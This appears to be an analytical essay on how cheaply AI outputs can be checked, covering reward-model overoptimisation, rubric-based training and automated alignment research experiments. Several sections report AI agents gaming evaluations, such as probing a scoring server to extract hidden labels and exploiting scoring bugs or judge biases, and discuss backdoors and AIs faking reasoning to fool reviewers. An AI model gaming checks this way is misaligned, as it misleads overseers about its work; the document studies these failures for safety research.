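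### What makes checking cheap

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* lists five properties that make a task suitable for training AI:

1. **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
2. **Speed:** a check takes a few seconds.
3. **Scale:** an evaluator can check many solutions at the same time.
4. **Low noise:** the result of the check follows true quality as closely as possible.
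5. **Graded reward:** it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He reasons that neural networks learn from feedback, and easily verified tasks supply a lot of it quickly. As evidence, he notes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as he also notes, a benchmark that is hard to verify would struggle to become popular. Tasks that are hard to check seldom get a benchmark, so AI's results on them, good or bad, go largely unrecorded.

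Low noise and graded reward matter most for finding rare excellent work. When right answers are rare, even a slightly noisy test can accept more wrong ones than right ones. A pass-or-fail test also can't separate a brilliant solution from an adequate one. Wei suggests averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples to get a graded score. That works for grading the system that wrote the answers, but it doesn't rank two passing answers to the same problem.

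Wei's model case is the problem of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length one. Google gave problems of this type to AlphaEvolve, an AI system that improves solutions by guessing and checking. Wei thinks the problem has all five properties, and it does if the aim is to beat the current record, since a program can confirm that the small hexagons fit and measure the large one. But these checks don't show that a packing is the smallest possible, which would require ruling out every smaller one.

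People can also make checking cheaper by preparing for it. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition problem at once, and with thorough tests they can judge a program without reading it. A list of famous Dutch footballers helps a marker with the question "Name a Dutch soccer player", though some answers would still need looking up. If preparation takes F hours and cuts the time per check from h hours to c, it pays for itself once the number of outputs exceeds

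F / (h − c).

If tests take ten hours to write and save half an hour of reading per program, they make up for that time after 20 programs. With thousands of attempts to check, a great deal of preparation is worthwhile. But some preparation requires already having the answer, such as writing an answer key, which nobody can do for an unsolved problem. A programmer can still write tests for a faster sorting routine before anyone has found one.

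Wei also gives cases where checking an output is no easier than producing it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. A diet such as "Eat only bison and broccoli" takes seconds to propose and years to test.

Even when an answer can be checked, the check may be too expensive to repeat for every candidate when selecting the best one. *The NP genie*, a discussion on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, is about questions whose answers people could check. One suggestion is to ask which charitable programmes would show excellent results in a large randomised trial. The trial would be a good check on a single answer, but nobody could afford to run thousands of trials to find the best one.

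### The argument for delegating research

Leike and Christiano are interested in checking because they hope to hand much of alignment research to AI systems. Leike proposes a "minimal viable product": an AI system just capable and trustworthy enough to speed up alignment research, with people concentrating on evaluating what it produces. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* adopts the same goal and sets the level at that of top human experts or above. The argument applies to other research too, and it has three premises:

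1. A criterion for good work exists, and evaluators can tell when an output meets it.
2. Applying the criterion costs less than doing the work.
3. False acceptances stay rare even when training pushes the producer to pass.

Readers of Leike's proposal argued about all three in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). Wentworth objects to the first, arguing that evaluation is easy in mathematics, physics and computer science because those fields have robust mathematical definitions of the things they study. Even in physics, he says, evaluation isn't easy where such definitions are missing, and alignment doesn't yet have any. Christiano replies that people can recognise a robust definition more easily than they can come up with one. If so, AI systems could help to supply the missing definitions.

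Leike adds that if nobody could evaluate alignment proposals, purely human research would be in trouble too, since a person who found the solution couldn't convince anyone else. The computer engineer Wei Dai expects the opposite problem. He says people too readily accept informal arguments with hidden flaws, and cites the history of philosophy and cryptography. Wei Dai's argument is stronger, because Leike shows that researchers badly need a criterion for evaluating proposals but not that they have one.

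Leike concedes part of the point elsewhere. In a comment in *All of janleike's Comments + Replies*, he is less hopeful about philosophy, where he can imagine an AI writing a charismatic manifesto that is persuasive and very hard to refute. In a post on X, he writes that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. Tasks are *crisp* if they have clear success criteria that experts agree on, and *fuzzy* if they don't. The first premise is safe to assume for crisp research but doubtful for fuzzy research.

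### Counting the cost of the rejects

Leike's best evidence for the second premise comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes at least 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. Review committees still agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and Leike puts their agreement on the papers rated highest at 94%. If the 94% counts papers that neither committee rated that highly as agreements, it is no evidence of skill. Two committees that each gave the rating to 3% of papers at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

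For rare work, the cost of checking has to include the outputs that the evaluator rejects. If a share b of outputs deserves acceptance, an evaluator has to check about 1/b of them to find one. Delegation then saves people's time only if

c / b < g,

where c is the cost of one check and g is what it would cost people to produce such an output themselves. With Leike's figures of 12 and 1,000 hours, b must be above 1.2%, or about one in 83. If only one AI-written paper in 200 is worth accepting, reviewers spend 2,400 hours on each good one, and researchers would do better to write it. A cheap first filter would reduce the bill but also lose some good papers.

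The formula also shows why work can be worth delegating even if checking it takes longer than the AI system took to produce it. The AES attack is an example, because the two researchers who checked it would have been unlikely to find it themselves in the time they spent checking it.

Christiano thinks people find good ciphers, attacks and formal definitions easier to recognise than to invent. Wei Dai objects that this leaves out the work of learning how to check them. He guesses that designing AES took about a tenth of the effort of finding out which attacks a cipher must withstand. He adds that cryptographers still can't prove that AES is secure.

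Both can be right. The learning that Wei Dai describes is preparation that takes a lot of effort once and then makes every later cipher easier to check. In a young field nobody has done much of this preparation yet, so the first outputs will take the most effort to evaluate.

### Outputs optimised to pass

Wentworth's main objection is to the third premise. If an AI system learns to write proposals that look promising to a reviewer, it also has an incentive to write ones that fool the reviewer. His counting argument is that nearly all the ten-page documents a reviewer would consider good alignment proposals are bad, because actually being good is a further, complicated requirement, and each such requirement shrinks the set exponentially. Another commenter in the 2022 discussion illustrated this by supposing that 2^200 proposals look promising and 2^100 of those are correct. A system that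 chose at random among the promising ones would be right once in 2^100 times, and selecting harder for a promising appearance wouldn't improve its chances.

Christiano replies that the same count would imply that nearly all promising proposals by human researchers are worthless, which is false. The count assumes that an author is equally likely to write any promising document, which is not true of any real author. It also ignores the quality of the evaluation, which he thinks must matter. He says that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work if the review is short, but that good work soon becomes easier if the review is long and includes well-informed critics. Wentworth answers that people can trust a human colleague partly because they can follow the colleague's thinking. An AI system may find it easier to fake a line of thought that people can follow than to think that way.

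The concern behind the counting argument doesn't depend on the count, so it stands even though the argument proves too much. Training a producer against an evaluator removes the mistakes the evaluator catches and leaves the ones it misses, so a false positive rate measured beforehand on ordinary outputs will be too low. Iyengar found something similar without any deception, when wrong programs from stronger models passed the same tests more often than those from weaker models.

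In one of Leike's examples, an evaluator needs knowledge more than time. Someone who controls only the randomness used in training can give an AI model a backdoor, a hidden way to trigger bad behaviour. A reviewer who doesn't know this could read malicious training code line by line and approve it. Leike also warns that the reviewer can't test the code by running it if it might be harmful. Rewriting it from scratch could then be easier than finding the flaw.

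Optimists answer that hidden flaws tend to be easy to recognise once a critic points them out. This is reportedly true of entries to the Underhanded C Contest, whose competitors write innocent-looking programs that misbehave. Sceptics reply that people wouldn't notice the best-hidden flaws, so the absence of known examples is weak evidence that there are none. Researchers could, however, plant flaws and measure how long reviewers take to find them. Reliable AI critics might shorten the search.

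### Accepting no bad proposals

Leike agrees that people will eventually find it very difficult to tell good AI-written proposals from ones that only look good. But he argues that it would be enough for them to accept no bad proposals, even if they also rejected good ones, because "you can compensate bad recall with compute".

Suppose that 1% of proposals are good. If a lenient evaluator accepts 90% of the good proposals and 5% of the bad ones, about 15% of the proposals it accepts are good, and it finds one good proposal in every 111 attempts on average. If a strict evaluator accepts 10% of the good proposals and 0.01% of the bad ones, about 91% of the proposals it accepts are good, but it needs about nine times as many attempts, or 1,000 on average, to find each good one.

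This exchange works only if the strict evaluator has some chance of accepting every type of good proposal. If it always rejects proposals that rely on an unfamiliar idea, making more of them only produces more rejections. That may be acceptable to someone who needs a steady supply of sound work, but it is a serious loss to someone looking for the best output in a thousand.

Leike doubts that people can reach the strict standard unaided, although he doesn't rule it out for the first AI systems that do useful alignment research. He is more optimistic about people who have AI help with the evaluation.

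The examples differ widely in how the two costs compare:

| Task | Cost of producing | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Program that obviously halts | Trivial | Trivial |
| Sum of two 900-digit numbers | Low | About the same |
| Essay full of factual claims | Low | Often higher than writing it |
| New diet | Seconds to propose | Years of trials |
| Completed Sudoku | Moderate | Very low |
| Route below a given length | Can be very high | Very low: add up the distances |
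| Attack on HAWK-256 | About 60 hours of work by AI agents | About four hours on a server |
| Machine-learning paper | At least 1,000 hours | About 12 hours for a verdict, much more to repeat the experiments |
| Attack on 7-round AES | A week for Claude | Nearly a month for two researchers |
| Shortest possible route | Can be very high | Can be very high: rule out every shorter route |
| Secure cipher | High | No complete check known |

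## Describing quality above anything in the training data

An evaluator can check an output quickly only if it has criteria to check against, and those criteria usually come from ordinary work. If a reward model is trained on 100,000 pairs of average answers, its training data contains no answer far better than the rest, but it still needs to give such an answer the highest score.

Developers have three main ways to specify quality in advance. They can write a program that computes a score, train a reward model on comparisons, or write a *rubric*, which is a list of weighted criteria that an evaluator uses to mark the output. All three can score work unlike anything seen before, but they rely on different assumptions about that work.

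### Computing the score

AlphaEvolve, the Google system behind Wei's hexagon example, is a coding agent for open scientific problems (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). It needs a score that a program can compute, so the user supplies an evaluation function, which AlphaEvolve cannot change. A language model writes variations on the better programs found so far, the evaluation function runs and scores them, and the next round builds on the highest scorers.

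Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. One of them concerns non-negative functions f on the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. Sliding a mirror image of f across f and measuring the overlap at each position t gives the function's autoconvolution,

(f∗f)(t) = ∫ f(x) f(t − x) dx.

The score of f is the highest point of this curve, adjusted for the size of f:

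S(f) = max (f∗f)(t) / (∫ f(x) dx)².

Mathematicians want to find the largest constant C such that S(f) ≥ C for every f. Each function f gives an upper bound of S(f) on C, so lower scores are better. A constant function scores 2. The function 1/√(2x + 1/2) scores π/2, or about 1.5708, which mathematicians once conjectured was the best possible. Computer searches over step functions then reached 1.50992, and AlphaEvolve reached 1.5032.

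A program can score a function this good even if nobody has seen one before. The autoconvolution of a step function with equal steps consists of straight segments, so the program can find its highest point by checking the corners. A score of 1.5032 therefore has exactly the same meaning as a score of 2. The great advantage of a computable objective is that it has no training distribution for an output to fall outside. The best possible score is still unknown, and the best proven lower bound on C is only 1.28.

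Anyone who uses a computable objective assumes that the formula, as programmed, captures what they want for every object a search might find, including ones they never imagined. This assumption failed for Georgiev and colleagues on a related problem, the first they tried. They let AlphaEvolve propose any function, and their program estimated the integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function that exploited the estimation method and got an impossibly high score. The flaw was in the program, since the definition it computed was sound. They would now allow only step functions with fixed steps, which worked on the similar problems.

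*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes a cruder version, in which a program returns an unexpected type of data and the evaluation function wrongly gives it a high score. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) warns mathematicians that what AlphaEvolve's results mean depends on the test cases, the penalties and even the stopping rule.

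The score also has to improve as a search gets closer to a solution. One of the problems is to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions without overlapping. If the score were the number of spheres in a valid arrangement, nearly all small changes would leave it the same or make the arrangement invalid. Georgiev and colleagues instead fixed the number of spheres and scored the total overlap, which a search can reduce gradually to almost zero. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 to 593 in this way. Other AI agents had raised it to 604 by May 2026, and the best proven upper limit in Georgiev and colleagues' table was 868.

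Google DeepMind (2025) reported that, in an early trial on more than 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. People chose these problems because they could score solutions with a formula. Nobody knows how to write such a formula for medical advice or a research proposal. Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve excels where existing ideas are enough but nobody had spent the time to find the right combination of them, and that it is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new insight.

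### Learning the score from comparisons

A reward model replaces the formula with a pattern learned from examples. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

and training adjusts the scores r to fit the recorded preferences. Developers have to assume that whatever separated better from worse answers in the examples will keep doing so beyond them. The assumption can fail for something as simple as length. If longer answers were always better in the examples, the reward model may keep adding marks for length long after the extra text has stopped helping. A model trained to predict a paper's impact has the same problem with a paper unlike its predecessors.

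Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of over-optimisation in language models. Developers had often seen it, but measuring it needed more human judgements than anyone could afford. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, and trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. As they optimised a language model against a small reward model, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

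They measured the amount of optimisation by the *KL divergence*, which says how far a trained model π has moved from the original model π₀:

KL(π‖π₀) = the average of log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) over the trained model's outputs y.

It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the trained model favours outputs that the original seldom produced. Best-of-n selection has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed

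- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n selection, and
- d(a − b·log d) for *reinforcement learning*, which changes the model itself so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

Here a describes the early gain and b describes how quickly it turns into a loss. For best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula using up to 1,000 attempts, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000.

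Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their scores stayed reliable for longer. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the number of comparisons, so a developer can't use their work to calculate how many would be enough.

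If the reward models' errors had been normally distributed and unrelated to quality, the gold score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues think it fell mainly because optimisation pushed the answers outside the range the reward models had learned from. Their experiment doesn't show whether people would have agreed with the gold model, which was itself a reward model. A user reading the winning answer might not notice the problem. Gui and colleagues examined wrong programs with very high scores and found polished work rather than malformed code.

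### Errors at the top of the range

Developers often limit over-optimisation by penalising movement away from the original model. They look for the model π that maximises

E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where r(y) is the score of output y and β is the strength of the penalty. The solution, which researchers call a tilted policy, multiplies each output's original probability by an exponential of its score:

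π(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp( r(y)/β ).

An extra 0.1 of score makes an output about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others at β = 0.1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.01, so a smaller β means harder optimisation. The penalty doesn't improve the judge. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, asked which of a judge's errors do the most damage to a tilted policy. Their Theorem 1 makes two assumptions. The true quality q of the original model's outputs is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that an output of quality 0.9 is better than 90% of them. The judge's score is a function f(q) that may change the ranking but leaves the scores evenly spread too. The KL divergence then depends only on β, whatever the judge's errors, and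 the expected true quality of the trained model's outputs is

∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u)·e^(u/β) du / ( β(e^(1/β) − 1) ).

Here f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of an output that the judge scores at u. The factor e^(u/β) is largest at u = 1, so the result depends mostly on the outputs the judge scores highest.

Suppose a judge ranks the best 10% of outputs in reverse and all the others correctly. It gives its highest scores to outputs that only just belong in the top 10%, and it scores the very best output at 0.9. A second judge makes the opposite mistake, ranking the top 10% correctly and the bottom 90% in reverse. The formula gives these expected qualities:

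| β | Best-of-n with the same KL divergence | Correct judge | Top 10% reversed | Bottom 90% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 attempts | 0.900 | 0.890 | 0.642 |
| 0.05 | 19 attempts | 0.950 | 0.923 | 0.842 |
| 0.01 | 99 attempts | 0.990 | 0.910 | 0.990 |

When the judge ranks the top 10% of outputs in reverse order, quality peaks at about 0.925, near β = 0.037, then falls towards 0.9 as optimisation gets harder, even though the judge ranks the other 90% correctly. When the bottom 90% is reversed instead, the judge is nearly useless for light optimisation but as good as a perfect judge at β = 0.01.

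Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors in judging the best outputs, and that ranking those outputs correctly is enough to prevent it. The table supports this only when optimisation is fairly strong. The two faulty judges perform equally well at about β = 0.033, which corresponds to about 30 attempts. With fewer attempts, errors among ordinary outputs do more harm. Finding a one-in-a-thousand output takes far more than 30 attempts, so the conclusion applies to that search.

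The assumptions leave out a good deal. Spreading quality evenly turns it into a rank, and the difference in rank between the best output in a hundred and the best in a thousand is tiny, even if only the second is a breakthrough. Making the score a function of quality gives equally good outputs the same score, which rules out a judge swayed by luck, length or polish. The top of the range is also only the top of what the original model can produce, because no tilt can make an output possible if π₀ gives it zero probability.

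### Writing criteria from the best examples

To correct a judge's errors on excellent answers, developers need examples of such answers, which the original model rarely produces. A stronger model can supply them, but a reward model may learn to reward the wrong features. Zhang and colleagues tried this with medical questions, training reward models on one pair of answers to each of 5,000 questions. When the pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading Google model, the resulting language model did worse than when they came from the original model. With both sets of pairs, an AI judge rated the language model's answers higher, but its score did not improve on HealthBench, a medical benchmark that uses physician-written criteria. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had picked up superficial features of the stronger model's writing. They acknowledge that other developers have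 succeeded with far more data, up to 20 million examples.

Their alternative is a rubric for each question. An AI judge decides whether an answer y to question x meets each criterion cᵢ, recording V(x, y, cᵢ) as 1 if it does and 0 if not. The score is the weighted share of criteria met:

r(x, y) = Σ wᵢ V(x, y, cᵢ) / Σ wᵢ.

A rubric can take a lesson from a stronger model's answer without copying its style, because a criterion such as "recommends an urgent scan" applies whoever wrote the answer. But an ordinary rubric often gives two strong answers the same score. Zhang and colleagues therefore refine it in a loop:

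1. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, writes a first rubric from the question alone.
2. An AI judge scores a pool of answers with the current rubric and picks the two highest.
3. GPT-4.1 looks for what separates these two answers, and adds or rewrites criteria accordingly.
4. The judge scores the pool again, and the loop continues with the new top two.

In one example, the question describes a girl with pain at the inner corner of her eye, chills and double vision. Both top answers correctly diagnose a dangerous blood clot behind the eye and score 18 out of 20, but only one mentions that she needs an urgent scan. GPT-4.1 adds the scan as a criterion, along with some smaller changes, and the scores become 25 and 22 out of 27.

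Zhang and colleagues used such rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model, by reinforcement learning. They then measured how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to those of Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size. In the table, "good" answers came from a cheaper Gemini model and "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the last row, the pool contained answers from 16 leading models.

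| Training | General questions | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 10.8% | 5.8% |
| Imitating Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | 35.9% | 25.8% | 26.0% |
| First rubric | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined on one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined on one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined on four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined on four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

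Better examples and more rounds of refinement both helped in every subject. The evidence for diversity is weaker. Diversity added one point on general questions, which could be due to chance with 1,000 test questions, and less than a point in finance. When Zhang and colleagues trained models for longer, those using the first rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. The refined rubrics delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

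### A rubric writer that also judges

GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria and then judged the winners, so part of the gain may come from training the model to produce answers that GPT-4.1 rates highly. Zhang and colleagues chose this deliberately, following Gao and colleagues, who used one gold model for both labelling and testing. With the same model in both roles, a difference between two rubrics must come from the examples used to refine them, not from a mismatch between the model that wrote the criteria and the model that applied them. That is a good reason to trust the comparison between rubrics, but it doesn't show that the answers are better by any standard other than GPT-4.1's.

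They offer two outside checks on this, both based on experts' criteria. From the first rubrics to the most refined, the HealthBench score rose from 0.300 to 0.351, and the finance score on PRBench, a benchmark of professional reasoning, rose from 0.269 to 0.302. These gains are smaller but harder to dismiss. Both benchmarks also use rubrics, so they could still miss faults that rubrics tend to miss.

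Even the refined rubrics were poor at telling strong answers apart. Zhang and colleagues took pairs of strong answers from Qwen3-8B and checked whether the rubric favoured the one that GPT-4.1 preferred. The first rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on 40.3% of pairs and the most refined on 47.9%, with ties counted as errors. For pairs of weaker answers from the untrained model, agreement rose from 66.2% to 69.8%. Refinement therefore improved agreement more for the strong answers, where accuracy matters according to the theorem.

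The experiment also stays below the quality of the best existing work. All the "great" answers came from models that were already stronger than the one in training. Even with the most refined rubrics, the trained model lost about 60% of its comparisons with Qwen3-8B on general questions, 66% in health and 50% in finance. The experiment is good evidence that rubrics can transfer some knowledge from stronger models, but it doesn't test whether a rubric would still rank answers correctly if they were better than any in the pool.

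### Meeting the criteria with worse answers

Several 2026 studies looked at what happens when a model trains hard against a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two problems: a judge that misapplies the rubric and a rubric that leaves something out. Some of the same researchers worked on *Chasing the Tail*.

To study misapplied rubrics, researchers trained models with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and had three leading models check its marks. In medicine, the share of criteria newly marked as met that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. Typically the judge had accepted half of a two-part requirement or given credit for something the answer only implied. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

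Using a stronger judge helped much less with gaps in the rubric. After medical training with that judge, the three checker models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

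Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is how rubrics divide marks. In theirs, about 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain and less than 9% to faults it should avoid, because nobody can list every way of being wrong or long-winded. A model can then gain marks by adding material. This explanation is plausible, but they have not tested it by changing the balance. The worked example in *Chasing the Tail* has a similar balance, with 24 of its 27 points for content and three for avoiding a wrong diagnosis.

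GPT-4.1 also compared answers without a rubric in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but rubric training clearly helped there. The starting models may explain much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues began with a raw model that won only 5% to 11% of its comparisons, so almost any sensible training would improve it. Mahmoud and colleagues began with a model that its developer had already trained to answer questions, so further training had more room to make it worse.

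Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues saw in reward models. On difficult HealthBench questions, the training judge's score climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then declined. To counter this, they leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick earns marks every time. For their largest model, leaving out about half raised the stronger judge's scores late in training by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. The peak scores hardly changed in medicine and rose by about two points in science, so the method mostly keeps a model from getting worse.

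The judge's biases are another weakness. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, and the model learned to exploit it in six of eight trials. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes finding and repairing a rubric's defects before training. That could remove loopholes, but whoever repairs the rubric still has to know what a good answer would contain.

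### Merits that nobody listed

Anyone who grades with a rubric assumes that it already lists whatever would make an unseen answer better. In the medical example, only the losing answer explained how an infection near the eye can spread backwards through veins that have no valves. Neither version of the rubric has a criterion for this, so the explanation earned nothing. That may be the right result for a patient who urgently needs a scan, but in research an unlisted explanation could be the most valuable part of the work.

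The refinement loop can reward a new merit only if some answer in the pool already has it and GPT-4.1 recognises it as a merit. Adding answers from more models makes the first condition easier to meet, but the second depends on GPT-4.1's ability. Researchers working on weak-to-strong training study how far a less capable evaluator can guide a more capable system.

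## Judging work beyond the evaluator's own ability

A reward model or a rubric reflects the judgement of whoever supplied its examples or criteria. If an AI system's work is too advanced for them to judge, collecting more examples from them won't help, because they will sometimes favour the wrong answer.

How serious this problem is depends on the task. A task is crisp if experts agree on what counts as success, as in proving a theorem, and fuzzy if they don't, as in deciding what a paper implies. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) points out that many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise a picture of a bus, even though few could define exactly what makes it one. A task is *hard to supervise* if people's judgement of it is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed without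 good evidence that light travels through an invisible "aether", so consulting more of them would not have exposed the mistake.

### Numbers, experiments and arguments

Carlsmith sorts research into three domains by how people evaluate it:

- **A number to raise.** Some work has a clear quantitative measure, such as how accurately a language model predicts internet text.
- **Normal science.** Biologists and physicists also ask whether an experiment was well designed, how to interpret it and what to try next.
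- **Conceptual research.** In philosophy, futurism and some political debates, people can only think about a piece of work and argue over it.

The first domain is the easiest, because an evaluator only has to see whether the number went up. Carlsmith is also fairly optimistic about normal science, where people have a good record of making progress and reaching agreement. He attributes this record to experiments, which keep testing ideas against data, and to people's skill at checking mathematics, even without a computer. Fields with less of either seem to him harder to evaluate, such as economics, where researchers often can't run controlled experiments. Conceptual research has neither, and its disagreements tend to last.

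The same idea can move between domains, because Carlsmith counts research as conceptual only if no empirical test is available by the time people have to judge it. General relativity was a conceptual advance, but astronomers could test it against the orbit of Mercury, so it would not count as conceptual research under this definition.

Science has a good record over decades, partly because later researchers corrected earlier misjudgements, as Bowkis and colleagues note. Someone trying to pick out the excellent work among a thousand new papers this month does not yet have those corrections.

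### Training on what people can judge

One way round the problem is to train an AI system on tasks that people can judge and rely on *generalisation*, the transfer of what it learns to tasks they can't. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will also be good at designing new ones. It is hard to confirm that the ability has transferred, because that requires judging the new tests.

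*Weak-to-strong training* lets researchers study this transfer by making the supervisor weak on purpose. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues introduced the method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). A weak model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The researchers have the correct labels, so they can measure how well the strong model does. Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

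PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Here "student" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher is 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 0.75. The strong model can beat the weak one because it may already have most of the ability it needs, and the labels only have to bring it out.

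### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an attempt to use AI agents to find better weak-to-strong methods. The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best of them recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

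Each agent had its own workspace and could read the others' findings and code. It proposed ideas, ran experiments and sent predictions to a server, which returned a PGR but not the correct labels. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score.

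One method, which scored 0.75, kept only the training examples whose labels best matched how the strong model already grouped similar examples. Wen, Qiu and colleagues call this idea "alien" in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, their technical report on the experiment, but they found most of the others simple. They needed far less time to understand and check the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them.

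The researchers next tried the two best methods on other tasks. The best recovered 0.94 of the gap in judging mathematical answers and 0.47 in judging code, about twice the best human-tuned result on code. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but worsened the results on code.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method in the training of Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. It raised the score by half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect they applied the method badly, because they tried only one simple way of drawing out the model's own preferences. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 was apparently never tested this way.

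### What a score of 0.97 is evidence for

Some of the agents' entries raised the score without improving the training. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and had the student choose it and ignore the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents also extracted correct labels from the server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.

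Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. But Wen and colleagues had predicted none of the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

Even if the agents achieved the 0.97 legitimately, it is probably somewhat too high. They could submit as often as they liked, so they were selecting their methods on the test data, and the optimizer's curse applies. The 0.94 in mathematics is better evidence that the idea is good, because it comes from data that wasn't used to choose the method, although the researchers retuned the method's settings.

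However, testing on new data doesn't reveal every trick. Wen and colleagues found that methods exploiting patterns in the mathematics and code data also did well on questions from other sources or at other difficulty levels, presumably because the same patterns held there. To find out whether a high score reflects an excellent idea, an evaluator therefore has to test the method on different types of task and look at how it works.

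The experiment is less informative about judging work beyond the evaluator's ability than its subject suggests. The weak teacher stood in for a human supervisor, but a program with the correct labels judged the agents' ideas. Anthropic chose this research task because its results could be scored clearly.

### A follow-up on ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a larger experiment with more protection against gaming. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten faults out of small open models. The faults included deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each fault, five agents worked for up to 48 hours to raise a combined score on three to five benchmarks. The score was a geometric mean, so a method got zero if it left any benchmark unimproved. The researchers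 kept a further benchmark hidden from the agents and used it for testing.

On this hidden benchmark, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, their methods didn't generalise, which is a good reason to use several.

Beating an untrained model is a low standard, though, and the methods may have weakened the model's ability to follow instructions. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods passed the check for lost abilities because it used only 200 prompts and could not reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

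Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method outscored the best human idea on every one. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. In a fairer comparison, 30 runs in which agents started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which they chose their own direction.

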